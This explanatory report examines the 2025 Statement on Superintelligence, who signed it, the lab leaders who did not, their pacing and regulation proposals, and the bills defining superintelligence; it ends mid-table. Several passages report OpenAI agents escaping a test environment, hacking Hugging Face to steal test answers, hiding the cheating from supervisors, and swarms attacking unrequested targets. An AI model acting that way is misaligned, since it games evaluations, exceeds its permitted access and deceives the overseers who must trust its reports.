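# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: the AI lab leaders who did not sign it, and its critics

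## What the statement asks for, and which lab leaders did not sign

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work, until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. More than 130,000 people have signed, including Prince Harry and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of the best-known frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not sign, although several of them had signed a 2023 warning about human extinction from AI.

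### The sentence and its two conditions

The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. The first is that scientists broadly agree the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore stay if researchers agreed that they could control a superintelligence but most people still did not want one.

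The statement therefore describes a conditional prohibition, a ban that applies by default and ends only when stated conditions hold. It gives no date, whereas a pause halts work already under way, usually for a fixed time. The conditions are only a minimum, because the statement does not oblige a government to lift the ban once both are met. The ban covers development, so a company that built a superintelligence in its own data centre would be in breach even if it never released it. The statement does not specify who should impose the ban, who would judge the scientific consensus or how much support counts as strong, and several critics object to this vagueness.

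The one-sentence statement does not define superintelligence, but two accompanying texts do. The context note on the statement's website describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold, defining it as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every living person at mathematics, programming and most other mental work, but was poor at running a long negotiation, would be a superintelligence under the press release and probably not under the website's note. A ban based on the press release's definition would therefore take effect earlier. The website's version is the better guide to what people agreed to, because it appears directly above the text they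 signed.

Signatories disagree about what to call the proposal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it only requires adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at UNSW Sydney, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" in an article that Asia Times reprinted. She contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023.

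Williams's description is closer to the text. Russell's fits the first condition well enough but leaves out the second, under which a developer could satisfy every scientist and still face the ban because the public was unwilling. The Future of Life Institute also uses the word "ban", which Russell avoids, in the title of its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. However, Williams added the word "global", since the statement doesn't specify where the ban would apply.

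### Launch and signatures

The institute's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, but it was released months earlier. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted from it in Fortune on the morning of 22 October 2025, when the list had a little over 1,000 names.

The organisers sought signatories from well beyond computer science. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. The Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) described their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement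 while Trump's staff sought to reduce limits on AI development.

The blogger Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence research, signed the statement even though he would have written a different one. A signature is therefore best taken as agreement with the general demand rather than its exact wording.

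The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the evening of the launch, Zvi counted 32,214 within days, and the total was almost 65,000 by the end of October. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That figure is undated but must be from early November 2025, because the institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) already reported more than 120,000. A list of open letters that the institute updated in 2026 gives 134,015, so growth has been slow since the first five or six weeks. The institute checks each signature by email and filters out spam and duplicates.

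### The poll, and the claim about 95% of Americans

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll that bears on the second condition. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, then weighted the answers to match the national population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which the pollster defined almost as strictly as the website defines superintelligence. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks while proponents promise enormous benefits.

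Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) put three results at the top:

- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it;
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation;
- 5% supported what the institute calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

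The 64% combines two groups. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist and 34% would accept it once it was confirmed to be controllable. (Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.) Only the second group's position roughly matches the statement's, although the first group would presumably support the ban too. The 73% is weaker evidence of support for a prohibition, because it measures support for slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several, and regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular.

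Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not justify that figure, which counts everyone except the 5% who chose developing the technology "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counts 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, because it includes people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, an option that arguably describes the status quo. Another 16% fell into a group that the pollster labels ambiguous, and about 4% fell into no group. So some 31 of Tegmark's 95 points come from people who did not ask for superhuman AI to be stopped or delayed.

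Another part of the same survey also suggests that the headline figure of 5% understates support for unrestricted development. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about current AI capabilities, 39% supported it when they rated it as one approach among several. Those supporters alone make up about 6% of all respondents. A defensible summary is that nearly two-thirds of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions and about one in six accepted it.

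Two other polls also found majorities for restricting advanced AI. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, while 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. That pause would last until stronger regulations were in place, which is a milder demand than the statement's. A March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, found that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. All three surveys covered only the United States.

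### Who is missing from the list

The fullest record of who did not sign is *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement and holds the signatures. It covers eight companies as of November 2025. Six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody in the corporate leadership of those three companies had. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, were therefore not on the list. The entry for both Meta and xAI is "None", so Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had not signed either.

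Microsoft is not among the eight companies. The evidence that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, did not sign comes from press reports. Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, named him as missing, along with Altman, Amodei, Musk and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* names the same five people and reports that the statement's website displays their earlier remarks about the dangers of AI. This can cause confusion, because none of the five signed the statement.

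It is less clear whether Ilya Sutskever signed. He co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, which the institute's check did not cover, and neither Dupré nor Gizmodo mentions him as a signatory or non-signatory. He did sign a different text, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. According to the software developer Simon Willison, it had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei.

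Among the Chinese labs, the institute found no signatures at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, did sign. Zhang is the only head of a company in the check who signed, which weakens any claim that endorsing the statement is too risky for anyone competing in the field. Another executive who signed, Emad Mostaque, ran the image-generation company Stability AI in 2023.

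Only a small number of employees signed, fifteen across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but this shows that staff could sign while still working there. The institute's check found no signatories at Meta, while its October newsletter lists Meta researchers among the signatories. The check counted current staff, so a former employee or a recent departure might explain the difference.

### The two texts of 2023

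The absences drew attention because most of the same people had signed an earlier letter or statement about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk. None of the major companies complied, and O'Brien notes that Musk was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time. Altman did not sign and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

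The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later, with even less technical detail. It is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Suleyman, who then led the start-up Inflection AI, and Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. Mobile World Live called Meta a notable absentee. The xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu signed, but Musk is not among the leading names on the list.

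| Leader | Company in October 2025 | Signed in 2023 | Signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Extinction statement | No |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Extinction statement | No |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Extinction statement | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | Extinction statement | No |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Six-month pause letter | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Neither | No |
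| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Extinction statement | No signature on record |

The organisers of the extinction statement and the 2025 statement both wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge, a state in which people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that this is known. But the two statements asked very different things of a lab's chief executive. An executive can call preventing extinction a global priority and keep training larger models, and may even believe that a careful company should be the one training them. The 2025 statement would forbid the project that several of these companies have publicly named as their goal. A leader could therefore sign the first and not the second without contradiction, and without having changed their mind about the danger.

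### What a missing signature can show

Leaders of the American companies were probably asked to sign. Tegmark, the statement's organiser, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all major AI developers in the United States but had not expected them to sign, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom". He did not report any replies, so it is unclear who refused and who did not answer. It is also unclear whom he approached at Google and Microsoft, where Hassabis and Suleyman each run an AI division under a group chief executive, and whether he contacted the Chinese companies whose heads did not sign.

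The launch reports by O'Brien, Nolan, Dupré and Gizmodo contain no reply from any lab explaining why its leader had not signed. Dupré found Altman's silence "striking" given the earlier signatures. The missing signatures show that these leaders did not publicly endorse this text, but not that any of them opposes every limit on superintelligence. Tegmark's explanation, that competition leaves them no choice, is a guess about their motives, and he wants the US government to step in.

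## What the lab leaders said instead of supporting a prohibition

The warnings by Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk that the organisers displayed beside the statement predate it. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes two of them. Altman's description of superintelligence as "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" dates from February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and he originally wrote "probably the greatest threat". Musk's phrase "potentially more dangerous than nukes" comes from an August 2014 tweet.

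Amodei and Suleyman had also given their warnings before the statement existed. According to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of dated quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% in October 2023, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Suleyman said in April 2024 that "we shouldn’t be inventing it" until "we can prove unequivocally" that it is safe, which is very close to the statement's first condition.

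In October 2025, the month the statement launched, someone asked Altman whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind. He answered "Yes", but that doesn't show whether he supported a ban.

The same leaders were telling the public that superintelligence was close. Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", and he later forecast that it would arrive by 2030. Zuckerberg wrote in July that it was "now in sight". They could hardly object, then, that superintelligence was too remote to be worth banning. No direct reply to the statement from any of them has surfaced, so their position has to be inferred from what they proposed afterwards.

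### OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025

Two companies set out their views on 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the statement's launch. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025, reported in Rediff, 2025) that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly. It also wanted safety research to inform global decisions, such as whether to slow development while researchers study systems capable of recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, with each generation speeding up the next).

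This resembles the statement's demand for safety, but OpenAI wrote "deploy" where the statement has "development". Its rule would therefore let a company build a superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory, even though a system that nobody can control might do damage before its release.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new team at Microsoft to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works on particular problems, mostly within one domain, and has limited freedom to act on its own. His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of hard published cases, of which doctors solve about 20% at best.

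A system of that kind may fall outside the statement, because it would outperform people in only one domain. Suleyman also conceded that nobody he had met in any lab or government had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety, but he did not conclude that work should stop. He wrote that less safe versions might develop faster, and called this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together.

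### Testing models before release

In June and July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. All want outsiders to test frontier models before the public gets them, and all want a body that can limit access to dangerous ones. They differ over who should have the last word:

- Amodei, whose plan appeared in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants a federal agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
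- Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start out voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman wants an international forum under American leadership, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

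Amodei's plan is a licensing regime, in which a developer must satisfy a regulator before building or releasing a product. Hassabis's plan could become one. Critics mentioned in the same article fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply. As Axios describes them, the plans would also let a company keep pursuing superintelligence as long as each new model passed the regulator's tests.

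### Building the means to slow down later

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted the leading labs to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Anthropic gave few details and did not answer the magazine's questions about how the mechanism would work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Days later, as The Decoder reported, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

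The subject became urgent in July, when OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

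*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, turned this idea into a request to the US government. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development while it continues, or building the means to do so later. The letter asks only for the means, and does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause".

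Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other co-founders. A copy of the signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, begins with the most senior people, and Amodei is the only chief executive of a large lab among them. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind are also in that group. Altman is not, but he supported the letter's aim. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he discussed pacing tools with the White House. He wanted the government to hold both the tools and the decision to use them.

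The list also shows that lab employees find this request much easier to support than a ban. On the first day, it had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By November 2025, fifteen people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2025 statement. The comparison is rough because the letter followed a frightening incident and allowed anonymous signatures.

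On the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of "personal superintelligence", by which he means very capable AI that is available to everyone. He thinks the threat is that a few companies and governments will control the technology, and that wide access protects people from this. A prohibition would keep superintelligence from everyone and let the authorities decide when to lift the ban. He and the statement's signatories want incompatible things, which is not obviously true of the other leaders.

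### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Six weeks after the letter, the leaders' language became much stronger. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

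Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development in about that summer, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

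Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

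He also said that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have been of little use. He thought that current models could teach them more, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it applies to the 2023 pause letter and not to the 2025 statement, which doesn't stop anyone from studying models short of superintelligence.

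Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the same evening, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. The AP report includes Musk among those who said that development needs to slow down but attributes no specific commitment to him.

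OpenAI's policy paper that month came closest to the statement's form. OpenAI wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", apparently referring to full recursive self-improvement. It also asked governments for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop. This conditional refusal covers only one route to superintelligence and does not require the public's consent.

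### Anthropic's delay and what it would achieve

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) at the start of September that occasional decisions to slow down were not enough and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei announced the most concrete step since then on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones.

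Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, from everyone. He also wanted the government to be able to block both internal training and releases that posed an unacceptable risk. This proposal is closer to the statement than the agency he proposed in June, because it would let a regulator stop a model before it existed. The regulator would still have to find a reason to intervene, whereas the statement requires those who want to build to show that it is safe.

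*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, which describes six weeks as "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thought this slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, since a company may give up a good part of its lead without making the world much safer.

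The waiting period would cause a longer delay. Lifland's model suggests that a 14-day wait, applied to every new AI model as progress speeds up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. All of the delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said he wanted.

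Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85. Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, thought such criticism overlooked other sacrifices, including Anthropic's transfer of many researchers from improving its models to safety work.

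### How the proposals compare with the statement

| Proposal | Is building superintelligence allowed by default? | What triggers restraint? | Who decides? | Is public consent required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Nothing further; the ban applies until both conditions hold | Not specified | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Yes, but not deploying it without control | Findings of safety research | "Global decisions", with no body named | No |
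| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Yes, within limits on scope and autonomy | Doubt that people can contain the system | Developers, with hoped-for coordination | No |
| Testing before release (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis) | Yes | A model proves too dangerous | A federal agency, an industry-funded body or a US-led forum | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes | A later decision that progress is outrunning control | Governments, using tools that do not exist yet | No |
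| Personal superintelligence (Zuckerberg) | Yes | None; wide access is the safeguard | Developers and users | No |
| Coordinated slowdown (Amodei, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk) | Yes, at a slower pace | Agreement among companies, then among governments | Companies and governments | No, though Amodei wants time for public debate |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Yes | The company's own standards; each new frontier model | Anthropic | No |

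Every alternative allows development by default, and none gives the public a veto. Amodei comes closest when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but that falls short of a say in whether it should exist. Pacing is stricter than the statement in one respect, because it would slow the development of models that companies are training today, which the statement doesn't restrict unless they amount to superintelligence.

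### Whether their own views commit the leaders to signing

A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argues that the statement differs little from what some lab leaders had already said. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished there were more time. The post urges employees to press their leaders to sign. It calls the leaders' certainty that they can't coordinate "an awfully convenient belief" and argues that signing would create common knowledge that the labs want restraint, making it harder for each leader to dismiss coordination as impossible.

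The labs argue that if one company stops, the others will overtake it and the danger will remain. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic's June report argued that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a joint, verifiable pause by labs in several countries. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but a prohibition would bind its competitors too, so it is a poor reason for not signing the statement.

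A commenter on the post offered a better explanation for the leaders' reluctance. An executive who calls for a ban and keeps building can be accused of hypocrisy, and the statement doesn't say that signatories promise restraint only if everyone else is held to it. The organisers could have answered that objection by adding a sentence. "Prohibition" already implies a rule for everyone, so signing risks the executive's reputation rather than the company's competitive position.

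Coordination would not resolve all of Amodei's disagreement with the statement. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The statement would instead put the burden of proof on those who think superintelligence can be built safely, though it would not pause AI in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his optimism about safety without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would require an international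 agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

So the post's argument fits Musk and Hassabis better than Amodei, who rejects a halt on its merits. It is incomplete even for Musk and Hassabis, because a person can want slower progress towards superintelligence without wanting the public to be able to forbid it.

The Future of Life Institute made a harsher charge shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026), Tegmark accused the company of having "two faces" by warning the public about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute cited Anthropic's share filing, according to which its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and pointed out that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise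 to pause unsafe development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, asked the company to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for laws that make its competitors do the same.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Aguirre's request that it stop recursive self-improvement. In his second essay, published twelve days later, Amodei agreed that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement. But he treated recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, much of it routine, and proposed limiting its speed rather than stopping it.

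## Objections to the wording: can superintelligence be defined, and can its safety be shown first?

Amodei objects to what a halt would do, but Dean Ball, one of the statement's most prominent critics, also objects to its wording. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a former White House adviser who was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A month before the statement came out, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that general superintelligence had an 80 to 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. He argued against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later.

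In October 2025 Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly on X. According to Zvi, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Ball offered to discuss the statement live with Tegmark, and they debated in November 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates. Its host, Liron Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated.

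### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Ball argued that only a law could impose the ban, and that a law has to define what it forbids. People mean very different things by superintelligence, so legislators would have to choose one meaning. He expects that any definition they wrote would ban many systems that people want.

Ball's example is an imaginary future model, GPT-7, that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, advanced several sciences and sped up AI research. It is also better than any human at legal reasoning and coding. Ball expects such a system by roughly 2030 and sees nothing inherently dangerous in it. He predicted that a government enforcing a ban would in practice allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because it seemed "too scary".

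Tegmark replied that the term had a clear meaning before companies began using it loosely. For Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who wrote about such machines in the 1950s and 1960s, it meant machines that do everything far better than people, including AI research. He also cited a paper he had co-written that defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, the paper compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper is evidence that researchers can measure general ability, but they cannot use a scale that ends at the level of an educated adult to determine where superintelligence begins.

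The models of late 2026 already fit part of Ball's description. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that, in the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

These models still do not meet the definition on the statement's website, which requires AI to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Even a score of 100% would not show that the model outperformed all humans, because it only has to match the professional on each project.

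GPT-7 might not meet the website's definition either, though it would come closer to meeting the looser one in the press release. But a strict definition is hard to enforce in time, since nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when it was introduced in October 2025. If scores rise quickly, a company could build a system that meets the definition before a regulator noticed.

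Ball's assumption that a system like GPT-7 would be harmless also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Those agents were less capable than the model Ball imagined.

Zvi replies that the most vocal critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This is a good reply to Krishnan, who doubts that even human-level AI is close, but a weaker one to Ball, who expects GPT-7 by about 2030 and fears that a badly drafted law would cover it.

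### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal definition of superintelligence in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

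This is much broader than the statement's definition, because an AI system only has to match people, and only in a broad range of fields. A model that proves famous theorems and writes software at a professional level arguably qualifies already.

The ban would be permanent, without the statement's two conditions for lifting it. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

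The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six traits, any one of which is enough for a ban. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

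Reason argues that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the traits, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI.

The charge is largely justified. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, but it would still pause the frontier models that have these traits. The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents suggests that some models would also fail the test on deception. Reason also complains that the bill punishes AI for what it could do rather than for harm it has done. This complaint is weaker, because a law meant to prevent an irreversible disaster has to apply before it happens.

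The bill is therefore good evidence for Ball's prediction, but it does not prove that every definition must be this broad, because its sponsors wanted to halt frontier development anyway and had little reason to draft narrowly. A British bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel takes a different approach. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would curb AI that can seriously damage national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. That rule would not cover a system that only solved mathematics, but officials would have to work out whether a model had the capability it describes.

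Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, would avoid the problem by regulating computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty meant to put the statement into practice. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Officials could check compliance by tracking AI chips. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power.

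The limit is easy to define, but it would also cover many useful systems. The researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models date from 2025, and neither is close to superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, but no one could train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities, but they think this loss is justified.

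| Rule | What it prohibits | Does it cover the best models of late 2026? | Can officials apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
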